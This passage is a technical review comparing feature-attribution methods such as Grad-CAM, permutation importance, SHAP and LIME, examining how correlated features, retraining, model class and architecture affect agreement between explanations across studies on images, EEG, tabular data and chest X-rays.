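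They attribute this to extrapolation. If two features are strongly correlated, the training data contain almost no examples where one is high and the other low. Shuffling one of the features creates many such examples, and nothing in training determined what the model should predict for them. Hooker and Mentch compare this to shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender, which produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

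In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. A random forest learned the right pattern inside the narrow band where the data lay. Outside the band, it averaged training examples from both ends, so its predictions changed with $x_2$, and $x_2$ seemed important. A hundred neural networks trained on such data made similar predictions inside the band but very different ones outside it, and this erratic behaviour also inflates the importance scores.

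The inflated score reflects the model's actual response to $x_2$ in those regions, but real inputs almost never fall there. Grad-CAM uses only real images, so extrapolation affects only the permutation ranking and can lower tau even if the two methods would agree on ordinary inputs.

Extrapolation in a flexible model can also make permutation importance too high for correlated features compared with other features, although the usual warning is that the method underrates them. Their separate scores can still understate what they contribute together. Suppose a linear model has two features with weights of 1, a variance of $\sigma^2$ each and a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling either one raises the squared error by $2\sigma^2$. Shuffling them together, with each pair of values kept intact, raises it by $7.6\sigma^2$, nearly twice the sum of the separate scores.

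Conditional permutation avoids impossible combinations by drawing a feature's new value from the values that are plausible given all the other features. In a linear model, the expected rise in squared error is then

$$2\beta_j^2 \, E\big[\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid \text{the other features})\big]$$

For normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional permutation score is only 19% of the ordinary score. A correlated feature with a weight of 1 would rank the same as an independent feature with a weight of 0.44. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, conditional permutation and retraining without the feature both lowered the two correlated features' ranks for all three kinds of model.

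The conditional score therefore measures instead how much a feature adds to what the other features already reveal. Grad-CAM doesn't subtract this shared information, so switching to conditional permutation could lower its agreement with permutation importance rather than raise it. Conditional permutation on photographs would also require a model that can fill a region with content that fits the rest of the picture. A simpler option is to group strongly correlated units and shuffle them together. Another is the multi-pass version in the weather tutorial, which keeps the most important channel shuffled while testing the others. This can reveal the importance of a channel that carries similar information.

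### Uncertainty and repeated networks

The researcher can now rank the units by each score and calculate tau between the two rankings. Tau is coarse when there are few units. Six units form 15 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes tau by 0.13.

A bootstrap gives an interval for tau. The researcher samples images from the test set with replacement, recalculates both rankings, and records tau. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The resampled cases should be independent. If each patient contributes 200 short recordings, the researcher should resample patients, because treating the recordings as independent would make the interval far too narrow. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. It does not measure how tau would change with different units or a different summary of the heatmaps.

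Comparing architectures requires the same images and units for every network, with units no smaller than the cells of the coarsest heatmap. It also requires training each network several times. In *CAFO* (2024), which ranks the channels of time series, one run of a Vision Transformer ranked the channels in exactly the reverse order of all the other runs.

Each method's agreement with itself also needs measuring separately for each architecture. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same short recording at the top, middle or bottom of a larger frame of random noise. They trained networks on all three versions and checked whether feature permutation ranked the recording's values similarly wherever the recording appeared. On electricity demand data, the average tau was 0.94 for an LSTM, 0.48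 for a convolutional network and 0.04 for a transformer. Even a good second method could hardly agree with permutation scores as inconsistent as the transformer's. Some of the inconsistency may come from the network itself, which can use the same values differently at different positions.

### DEPICT

The DEPICT experiments by Jabbour and colleagues come closest to this kind of comparison for images. Besides the 15 classifiers with planted objects, they built 100 classifiers for artificial images. Each image contained any combination of six shapes (a circle and a rectangle in each of three colours). A classifier detected the shapes, multiplied each detection by a random weight between 0 and 1, and added up the results. Images with a total above the median belonged to the positive class.

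This design provides two references for checking an attribution method. The first is the set of weights, each multiplied by the standard deviation of the corresponding detection. The second is permutation importance applied directly to concepts. Jabbour and colleagues shuffled one shape's detections inside the classifier and measured how much its performance fell, without needing to alter any images.

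DEPICT does not need access to the classifier's internals, because it shuffles shapes between captions and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the images. Jabbour and colleagues repeated this 500 times for each shape and averaged the drop in AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

They also trained six classifiers to recognize ordinary indoor scenes, such as workplaces and shops, without planting any object. The table shows each method's linear correlation with shuffling inside the classifier and, in brackets, its correlation with the weights.

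| | Artificial shapes (100 classifiers) | Planted objects (15) | Ordinary scenes (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEPICT | 0.98 (0.92) | 0.90 (0.73) | 0.49 (0.35) |
| LIME | 0.72 (0.73) | 0.19 (0.15) | 0.30 (0.27) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.07 (0.08) | -0.05 (-0.10) | 0.17 (0.15) |

The first number in each cell of the bottom row is a direct comparison of Grad-CAM with permutation importance on the same networks. The two methods are essentially uncorrelated for the shapes and the planted objects. The results for ordinary scenes are too uncertain to interpret. Even DEPICT's correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from -0.01 to 0.79, and the generated images were good enough for only three of those six classifiers.

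Grad-CAM's poor result may be partly due to how Jabbour and colleagues turned heatmaps into scores. They marked every pixel with a positive Grad-CAM score, calculated the overlap (IoU) between the marked area and each object's outline, and averaged it over the test images. This method ignores the difference between strong and weak positive scores, and it favours large objects. If the marked area covers 40% of a picture, a remote control that covers 2% and lies entirely inside it gets an IoU of 0.05, while a couch that covers 20% and lies only half inside gets 0.20. Large objects would tend to score highly for all 15 planted-object classifiers, although each object was planted for only one of them. Because the correlation pools all the classifiers, this constant advantage pushes the correlation towards zero.

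The choice of class may also have hurt Grad-CAM on the artificial images. Jabbour and colleagues explained the predicted class, and about half the images belonged to the negative class. All the weights were positive, so in those images every shape counted against the prediction. A rectified heatmap of support for the negative class should avoid the most important shapes.

Neither problem fully explains the result. LIME's masks went through the same overlap calculation for the same predicted classes and still reached 0.72 on the artificial images. But LIME's masks contained only a few selected regions, while Grad-CAM's contained every positive pixel, so the conversion may have harmed Grad-CAM more. Averaging the original Grad-CAM scores within each object would be a better test.

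The references also favor permutation methods, because one is permutation importance itself and the other produces the same ranking when the features are independent and the model is linear. The experiments are good evidence that heatmap overlap doesn't recover permutation importance, but they can't show that Grad-CAM misrepresents individual predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues also trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, each on data in which the diagnosis exactly matched one attribute of the patient: age, sex or body mass index. Shuffling age in the text reduced the age classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.59. The researchers couldn't compute a Grad-CAM score for age, because nobody can outline it on an X-ray. The DEPICT result also needs some caution, because altering the patient's details changed how well a separate classifier recognized findings such as lung lesions.

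### Brain recordings

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between Grad-CAM and permutation importance, apparently the only published tau for this pair. Šarčević and Frid used electrical recordings of the brain (EEG) from 140 adults, half of whom had major depression. Each recording had 19 channels, one per scalp electrode. They cut the recordings into two-second segments and trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, to recognize depression. They trained five copies and tested each on people whose recordings it had not seen. On average, the copies classified 91% of people correctly.

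The 19 channels form 171 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means the two rankings put only 11 pairs in opposite orders. Tau would have a standard deviation of 0.17 if the rankings were unrelated, so the agreement is not due to chance. Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.93 with Grad-CAM and 0.89 with permutation importance. DeepSHAP was the outlier, with taus between 0.36 and 0.44 with the other methods.

The ranking labelled Grad-CAM can't come from Grad-CAM alone. InceptionTime's late feature maps have a time axis but no channel axis, so Grad-CAM can show when the important activity occurred but not at which electrode. Šarčević and Frid acknowledge this and supplement Grad-CAM with gradient times input, so any differences between channels must come from the latter. That would also explain the very high agreement with Integrated Gradients, which is closely related to gradient times input.

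Their version of permutation importance is also unusual. It measures the average absolute change in predicted probability when they shuffle a channel, not the loss in accuracy. They also standardized each channel, which removes the differences in units that can make gradients and permutation importance disagree even in a linear model. Both methods therefore rank channels by how strongly they affect the output, and theory predicts that such rankings will be similar.

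Šarčević and Frid averaged the scores over all five networks before ranking the channels, which cancels some of the noise in each method and may have raised the agreement further. They report that the standard deviation of scores between networks was more than half the mean, so a separate tau for each network, with an interval, would be more informative. The comparison with DeepSHAP has another weakness, because they calculated Integrated Gradients only on true positives but DeepSHAP on test segments in general.

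*EEGDecoder-x* classifies EEG recordings of people with Alzheimer's or Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. It calculates Spearman's rho between gradient-based and occlusion-based channel scores for each trial and shows the whole distribution. The same design would work for permutation importance if the researchers recorded the change in output for each trial.

### Image patches and table columns

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* applies Grad-CAM and permutation importance, which shuffles image patches, to the same 11 networks, but compares each method with human-drawn outlines rather than with the other method. If an outline contains 5,000 pixels, the score is the fraction of a method's 5,000 highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. On X-rays of patients with COVID-19, permutation importance scored higher than Grad-CAM for every network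 except one, which had not trained properly. On photographs of pets, Grad-CAM scored higher for all nine convolutional networks, and permutation importance scored slightly higher for the two Vision Transformers.

A random ranking would score about 0.18 on the X-rays and 0.30 on the pets, because those are the average shares of the image inside the outline. On the pets, shuffling patches scored between 0.29 and 0.37, often close to chance, possibly because a patch has no fixed meaning in those photographs or because one small patch rarely affects the prediction. These scores can't replace a correlation between the methods, since two methods that both score 0.35 may have no highly ranked pixels in common.

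Drawing a table's columns as an image avoids the problem of units, because each column has both a fixed meaning and a fixed location. *VG-TIE* gives every column its own position in a 64 × 64 image and draws its value as a coloured spot. The spot is green for values above average and red for values below, and it grows with the distance from the average. Lines connect some columns, depending on their values. *VG-TIE* ranks the columns globally by Grad-CAM score times brightness, and also calculates a version that subtracts the average for one class from the average for the other.

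On a diabetes dataset with eight columns, both Grad-CAM rankings put blood glucose first, as did feature importances from a random forest and from XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. The number of pregnancies ranked high in the Grad-CAM version that compares classes but low in the tree models. The researchers compared the rankings by eye and did not report a rank correlation. Because the tree importances come from different models, the disagreement could also reflect differences in what the models learned.

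A researcher could easily test the two methods against each other with VG-TIE by shuffling one column of the table at a time, redrawing the images, running the same convolutional network on them, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the Grad-CAM ranking. Some disagreement would be inevitable because changing one column's value can add or remove lines between other columns. Permutation importance would include the effect of those lines, but the Grad-CAM score at the column's own position would miss much of it. A column with an average value also leaves its position dark unless a line crosses it, so Grad-CAM gives it almost no credit for that sample, even if the network relies on the value being average.

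### Related methods

Comparisons of similar methods suggest that agreement between Grad-CAM and permutation importance will depend on the model. *Machine Learning Workflow to Explain Black-box Models for Early Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2022) reports Kendall's tau between SHAP and permutation importance for several models trained on tabular data. Tau was 0.82 for a random forest, 0.67 for a support vector machine and 0.41 for XGBoost. The correlation was perfect for a decision tree, but the tree used only three features, and two random rankings of three features match one time in six.

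Methods related to Grad-CAM can also disagree completely with other methods about which channel is most important. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) applies dCAM, a class activation map designed to keep sensor channels separate, to recordings of body movements. dCAM ranked the two hip channels as the most important, while SHAP ranked them last. A third ranking, based on a different classifier's accuracy on one channel at a time, also put the hips last. This only partly supports SHAP, because a channel that is useless alone can still matter in combination with others.

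## Retrained networks and other equally accurate models

Two models can predict equally well and still rely on different features. An accurate attribution method will then rank the features differently for each model, so low agreement between the two rankings isn't by itself evidence that the method is wrong.

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two features and some noise, $y = x_1 + x_2 + e$. All three have variance 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.95. The best linear model, $x_1 + x_2$, has an expected squared error of 1. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ use one feature each, and their error is only 10% higher. Permutation importance ranks $x_1$ first for the model $2x_1$ and $x_2$ first for the model $2x_2$. Both rankings are correct, because shuffling a feature has no effect on a model that ignores it.

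If the correlation were exactly 1, all three models would make the same prediction for every real input, but their permutation rankings would still differ. The models would use different evidence only in the sense that they would respond differently to inputs that never occur. The hundred neural networks that Hooker and Mentch trained on correlated features were close to this case, because they differed mainly where there were no data.

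### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : E[L(f)] \le E[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon\}$$

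The reference might be a rule that a hospital already uses, or a model trained on separate data.

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make conflicting predictions, from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same example seem equally plausible. Explanations can conflict even when accuracy is indistinguishable, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that this instability then affects anything people do with the explanation, such as advising someone how to get a different decision.

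Fisher and colleagues report the range of a feature's permutation importance over the whole set of good models, from the model that relies on the feature least to the one that relies on it most. They call this range model class reliance and measure it with their usual ratio of switched to ordinary loss. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is high, every good model does.

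In the example with two features, let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. The model $2x_2$ doesn't use $x_1$, so its reliance on $x_1$ is 1. For $2x_1$, switching $x_1$ raises the error from 1.1 to 8.9, a reliance of 8.1. The range for $x_1$ is therefore about 1 to 8.1, and by symmetry the range for $x_2$ is the same. The ranges don't show the trade-off between the features. The model that relies most on $x_1$ doesn't rely on $x_2$ at all.

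Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version that, like conditional permutation, measures only what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$. In the example, it ranges from about 1 to 1.4. Good models can differ widely in how much they use $x_1$, but hardly any of that use depends on information missing from $x_2$.

They applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants. Its formula is secret, so they trained models to predict its scores for violent reoffending from public records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. They set $\epsilon$ at 10% of the loss. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of earlier offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges don't overlap, so every near-optimal model in the class relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex,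 although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96). Applying the result to COMPAS itself also requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, whether directly or through related information.

Finding the two ends of the range means searching all the good models, including ones that no training run would produce. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to do this for linear and kernel models, but left neural networks as an open problem. Researchers who study neural networks usually train many copies and compare them. This samples only the models their training procedure produces, so the true range could be wider.

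### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with the same architecture and data split but changed the random seed, the order of the training examples, or the dropout rate. Dropout switches off random units during training. Most networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They also trained DenseNet-121 to recognize edema, a build-up of fluid, using a collection of 77,483 chest X-rays. They explained the predictions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

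To compare two networks $a$ and $b$, they trained a logistic regression to tell which of the two had produced a given explanation. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$, the consistency over $P$ pairs of networks is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right. For convolutional networks trained on digits with different seeds, the classifier was right about 97.5% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.05.

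Watson and colleagues emphasize a consistency of about 33% for deep networks against 94% for a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method that classifies examples by their similarity to training examples. These figures come from different datasets. The 33% is for DenseNet-121 on X-rays, explained with SHAP. With Integrated Gradients, DenseNet-121 scored only 17%. The 94% is for the SVM on digits, where the contrast is larger because the neural networks scored between 0% and 22%.

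The SVM's high score is expected because its training problem has essentially one solution, so a new seed or order of examples should produce nearly the same model. The comparison therefore shows that similar models get similar explanations, but it is not evidence that the SVM relies on better features.

Consistency also measures something different from rank agreement. Suppose one network always gives the top pixel a score of 0.50 and the next pixel 0.30, while its retrained copy always gives them 0.52 and 0.30. The rankings are identical, so Kendall's tau is 1. But a classifier can identify the network every time by checking whether the top score exceeds 0.51, so the consistency is 0.

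The measure can also miss disagreement, because it never compares the two networks' explanations of the same image. Suppose two pixels carry the same information. One network highlights the left pixel in half the images and the right pixel in the rest, and its copy does the reverse. The two explanations disagree for every image, but the two collections look the same overall, so the classifier does no better than chance at telling them apart and the consistency is 1.

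The low scores are thus good evidence that retraining changes explanations in a recognizable way, but they don't measure how far the rankings moved. Watson and colleagues attribute the differences to the networks and not to the explanation methods. Their most direct evidence is that when convolutional networks were trained with different seeds, their final layers were very similar but their convolutional layers differed considerably. Combining three DenseNets into an ensemble didn't improve consistency, which stayed at the 34% of a single DenseNet.

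Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used a measure that is easier to interpret. They counted how many of the highest-ranked features two networks' explanations of the same input had in common, and included only pairs of networks that predicted the same class. This restriction matters because, for up to about half the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy predicted different classes.

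For each setting they trained 100 networks, changing only the initial weights, only the order of the examples, only the random choices made by dropout, or all three. They used small fully connected networks on three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on two image datasets. On the tabular data, changing only the initial weights lowered the overlap about as much as changing all three, while changing only the order of the examples or only dropout lowered it less. The pattern was similar for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation.

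The number of good models didn't predict how well their explanations agreed. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights usually left fewer networks within a given distance of the best accuracy, but the explanations of those networks agreed less. On the image data, including less accurate networks hardly changed how much the explanations overlapped.

The source of randomness also mattered less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely there, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values while the top 10% of a table may contain only a few. But this can't explain the difference, because two random rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, however many features there are. The type of network or the data could explain it, since no network was trained on both tables and images. Apicella and colleagues also warn that low overlap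 is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently inside.

One reason for this caution is that the explanation method may add randomness of its own. Hwang and colleagues separated this randomness from the effect of retraining for SHAP. They changed the training seed while keeping the explainer fixed, then changed SHAP's background sample while keeping the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than SHAP's sampling on small datasets, such as German Credit with 988 rows, and less on large ones, such as an income dataset with 45,960 rows. Some kinds of model were exceptions, and the researchers couldn't fully control which feature combinations Kernel SHAP sampled. Still, anyone who retrains a model and recalculates its SHAP values together may blame the model for changes that come from the explainer.

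### Changing a tuning parameter

Explanations can change even when nothing in training is random. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models differed in their training patients (100 splits of the data) and in the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small (100 values). Each combination of data and penalty has only one solution, so the random seed has no effect.

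The average accuracy was 98.4%, and models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they emphasized different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalized models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never for weakly penalized ones. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The disagreement was only partial. The top 50 lists from the two extremes had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes, while two random lists would share between two and three.

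Researchers often deal with such variation by averaging the explanations of many models. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 of the fitted models and reported the top 50 genes. Forty-three of the reports combined genes typical of strong penalties with genes typical of weak penalties more fully than any single model in the average did. Each gene had support from some model, but none of the researcher's models relied on that combination. The reported genes also depended on the range of penalties the researcher tried.

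In another test, Bensmail reconstructed a published study of disease markers and refitted its model on 20 resampled versions of the data. The closest refit's list included 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene appeared in all 20 lists. The refits differed in their patients as well as their models, but agreement didn't recover when Bensmail explained them all on the same patients.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

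If a penalty can change the ranking within one kind of model, switching to another kind might change it more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested this on 24 tabular datasets. It trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression on each dataset, with three seeds. It compared SHAP rankings only on test examples for which all five models predicted the same class, which were 68% of the total on average. This gave 93,510 comparisons, one for each of the ten pairs of models in each of 9,351 explained cases.

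Across all pairs, 35.4% had a Spearman's rho below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls this the "Explanation Lottery", since a person's explanation depends on which model an institution happened to choose. A smaller comparison added neural networks and a second linear model. The average values of rho were:

| Models compared | Main study | Comparison with neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tree models | 0.68 | 0.72 |
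| Two linear models | | 0.83 |
| Two neural networks | | 0.55 |
| Tree and linear | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Tree and neural network | | 0.51 |
| Linear and neural network | | 0.51 |

The two columns differ noticeably for tree and linear models, and the study doesn't explain why. The extra linear model is unlikely to be the reason, because six linear models checked separately had average correlations with trees of only 0.39 to 0.47.

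The correlations also depended on the type of tree model. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and their correlations with one another were 0.71 to 0.73. Their correlations with the random forest, which averages independently grown trees, were only 0.59 to 0.61.

The disagreement extended to the most important features, with at least one of the top three differing in 77% of pairs. Swapping the third and fourth features is enough to produce such a difference, however, and only 8% of pairs had none of their top three in common. On census data about income, XGBoost mostly emphasized marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression emphasized education, sex and age. The relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so a model can use information about sex without using the sex column.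 An auditor who looked only for the sex column would flag the logistic regression and might miss XGBoost.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem intended to show that the gap between model classes is unavoidable. For models that predict the same classes, let $\Delta$ be the average rho between two tree models minus the average rho between a tree model and a linear model. The theorem assumes that the true function behind the data, $f^*$, contains at least one interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. It then states that $\Delta$ is at least some constant $c > 0$, that the gap persists with unlimited data, and that adding interactions never reduces it.

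The proof begins with the SHAP value of feature $j$ in a linear model, $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which doesn't depend on any other feature. A tree model that has learned an interaction between features $i$ and $j$ gives feature $i$ a score of roughly

$$\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i) + \alpha_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x}_i)(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

As the data grow, all tree models are supposed to approach $f^*$, so the correlation between their SHAP rankings approaches 1. The interaction term is supposed to reorder the features in a share of cases proportional to its strength, which keeps the correlation between tree and linear models' rankings below $1 - c|\alpha_{ij}|$.

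The last step fails for $f^* = 2x_1 + x_2 + ax_1x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. A model that has exactly learned this function gives $x_1$ a SHAP value of $2x_1 + ax_1x_2/2$ and $x_2$ a value of $x_2 + ax_1x_2/2$. The linear model with the lowest squared error is $2x_1 + x_2$, with SHAP values of $2x_1$ and $x_2$. The interaction adds the same amount to both features' values, so the two models rank the features identically, however large $a$ is.

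The proof mistakenly counts the cases where a feature's score changes sign, which need not change the order of the features. With three or more features, an interaction can move two of them past a third, so a gap is possible. But the theorem also requires the assumption that interactions change the rankings often enough.

The step about tree models has a different problem, which is that the theorem defines models as equivalent if they predict the same classes, whereas the SHAP formulas describe the scores behind those classes. If predicting the same classes were enough to make the explanations of two tree models converge, it would also be enough for a tree model and a linear model, and no gap would remain. The argument works only if the scores of all the tree models converge to the same function. On the study's real datasets, the scores were evidently far from doing so, since the average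 correlation between tree models was 0.68.

### How strong the evidence is

Thackshanaramana considers one experiment decisive. On each of 20 datasets, the study trained two XGBoost models on the same training data with different seeds, as well as a logistic regression. The correlation between the two XGBoost models was exactly 1.000 with no variation, while that between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.37. The study concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement.

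The two XGBoost models may have been identical. As Bensmail notes, boosted trees involve no randomness unless each tree uses a random sample of the rows or columns. XGBoost doesn't sample either by default, and Thackshanaramana reports using default settings. Changing the seed would then have no effect on the model, which would guarantee a perfect correlation. When Bensmail turned sampling on, boosted trees with different seeds still mostly shared one explanation, so agreement within this class may be high, but comparing identical copies can't show that.

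The neural networks also fit the theory poorly. Their explanations agreed with one another (0.55) only slightly more than with those of trees or linear models (0.51). Thackshanaramana attributes this to randomness in training and acknowledges that it complicates the theory. Consistent with this, Watson and colleagues and Apicella and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a network's explanations considerably. Knowing that two models are both neural networks therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well their explanations will agree.

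Part of the gap may also come from the explainers, because the study used different versions of SHAP for different models. It explained the tree models with TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees, and the logistic regression with Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP's random sampling contributed little variation, but the two algorithms can fill in absent features differently, which matters when features are correlated.

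Results from LIME, which treats all models alike, are consistent with this. On five datasets, the average correlation between tree models was 0.66, almost the same as with SHAP. The correlation between tree and linear models was 0.58, so the gap was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana suggests that LIME reduces the gap because it fits a linear model around each example, which makes trees look more linear. Either explanation could be right, and the choice of datasets may also have contributed. Calculating Kernel SHAP for all five models with the same background data would help to identify the cause.

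The models also differed in accuracy. Logistic regression averaged 79.2%, and the tree models averaged 81.8% to 82.7%. The explanations for logistic regression may differ from those for the tree models partly because it missed patterns that the trees found.

The study turns its comparisons into a score for individual predictions. For an example $x$ and $k$ models that predict the same class, the Explanation Reliability Score is the average rho over all pairs of models:

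$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}(x)$$

Thackshanaramana treats a score above 0.7 as high agreement and a score below 0.5 as a sign that no single explanation is definitive.

The worked example is a COMPAS defendant whom all five models rated as high-risk. XGBoost gave the most weight to earlier convictions (0.38), followed by age (0.24), the degree of the charge (0.18), juvenile felonies (0.11) and sex (0.09). Logistic regression put age first (0.42), then earlier convictions (0.29), sex (0.16), the degree of the charge (0.08) and race (0.05). The study gives the correlation between the two rankings as 0.30. If a feature missing from one list ranks last there, the printed weights give squared rank differences that add up to 12, and

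$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 12}{6(6^2 - 1)} = 0.66$$

The original SHAP values may have had signs that the printed weights omit, which could account for the lower figure. With the weights as printed, though, the two models' explanations have different leading reasons but are fairly similar overall, and the pair wouldn't count as part of the Explanation Lottery.

The reliability score also depends on which models an institution includes. Based on the study's averages, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost alone would score 0.72, which counts as high agreement. Adding the random forest and the logistic regression would lower the average to 0.57, although the first three models' explanations would not change.

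## Image classifiers with different architectures

Two image networks can be about equally accurate and still produce attribution maps that barely correlate. The maps can differ even when the networks rely on the same parts of the image, because architecture determines the resolution of the maps and which layers an attribution method can use.

### Chest X-rays

In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet121 to detect pneumonia. For each of five attribution methods, they calculated Spearman's rho between the maps from the two InceptionV3 copies, and between the maps from an InceptionV3 and the DenseNet121. Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across architectures, while SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients gave the least similar.

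The same group used SSIM instead of rho in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They tested eight methods on pneumonia and on pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The networks were similarly accurate, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 for pneumothorax and 0.93 to 0.94 for pneumonia. As a lower reference point, the researchers also calculated the SSIM between a single network's maps of randomly paired X-rays.

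| SSIM between maps | Two copies of InceptionV3 | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Mismatched X-rays, one network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | below 0.50 | below 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM, pneumonia | above 0.50 | above 0.50 | 0.54 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.18 | above 0.18 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

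XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores within regions of the image, was the most stable method by this measure. On pneumothorax, however, XRAI maps of the same X-ray from two architectures were less alike (0.49) than maps of different X-rays from one network (0.63). Much of XRAI's stability also comes from the image itself. When Arun and colleagues replaced all the weights of the pneumothorax network with random numbers, the XRAI maps still had an SSIM of 0.81 with the originals, higher than the 0.64 between two trained copies of the network.

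Grad-CAM probably did best on rho because its maps are coarse. In both architectures the last convolutional layer is a grid of 10 × 10 cells, so each map contains only 100 values. Gradient maps have a separate value for every pixel, and small differences between networks can change how neighbouring pixels rank. Smooth maps also generally resemble one another more. On pneumonia, mismatched Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for plain gradients. But when Arun and colleagues randomized the weights, Grad-CAM's maps changed more than those of the other methods, so its stability isn't just insensitivity to the network.

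The SSIM results have no good upper reference point. The researchers compared the attribution methods with U-Nets trained to outline pneumothorax, and two such networks reached an SSIM of 0.98. But a U-Net's output is blank over most of an X-ray, which inflates SSIM, so an attribution map that covers the whole image is very unlikely to score as high.

### Predicting how authentic an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson compared six architectures instead of two, and measured consistency within each one more thoroughly. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity, or how natural rather than computer-made each picture looked. They took six networks that other researchers had trained, called backbones, and froze their weights. They then attached a small trainable network, called a head, to each backbone to predict the average rating, which makes the task regression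 rather than classification.

Five of the backbones (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3) were trained on labelled photographs. The sixth, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet-50 trained without labels to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten heads for each backbone, varying the random seed and the data split. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the human ratings and how similar the ten heads' maps were.

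| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Same, with image quality removed | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU, top 5% of pixels | LIME correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
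| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Average Grad-CAM correlations between architectures were low to moderate. The four non-VGG backbones mostly had positive correlations with one another, but the VGG maps differed from theirs. LIME correlations were also low, and were highest between the two VGGs. With pixel masking, the researchers' version of occlusion, average correlations were near zero except between the two VGGs (0.35). Correlations varied widely between pictures, and some pictures had correlations above 0.5 even with pixel masking.

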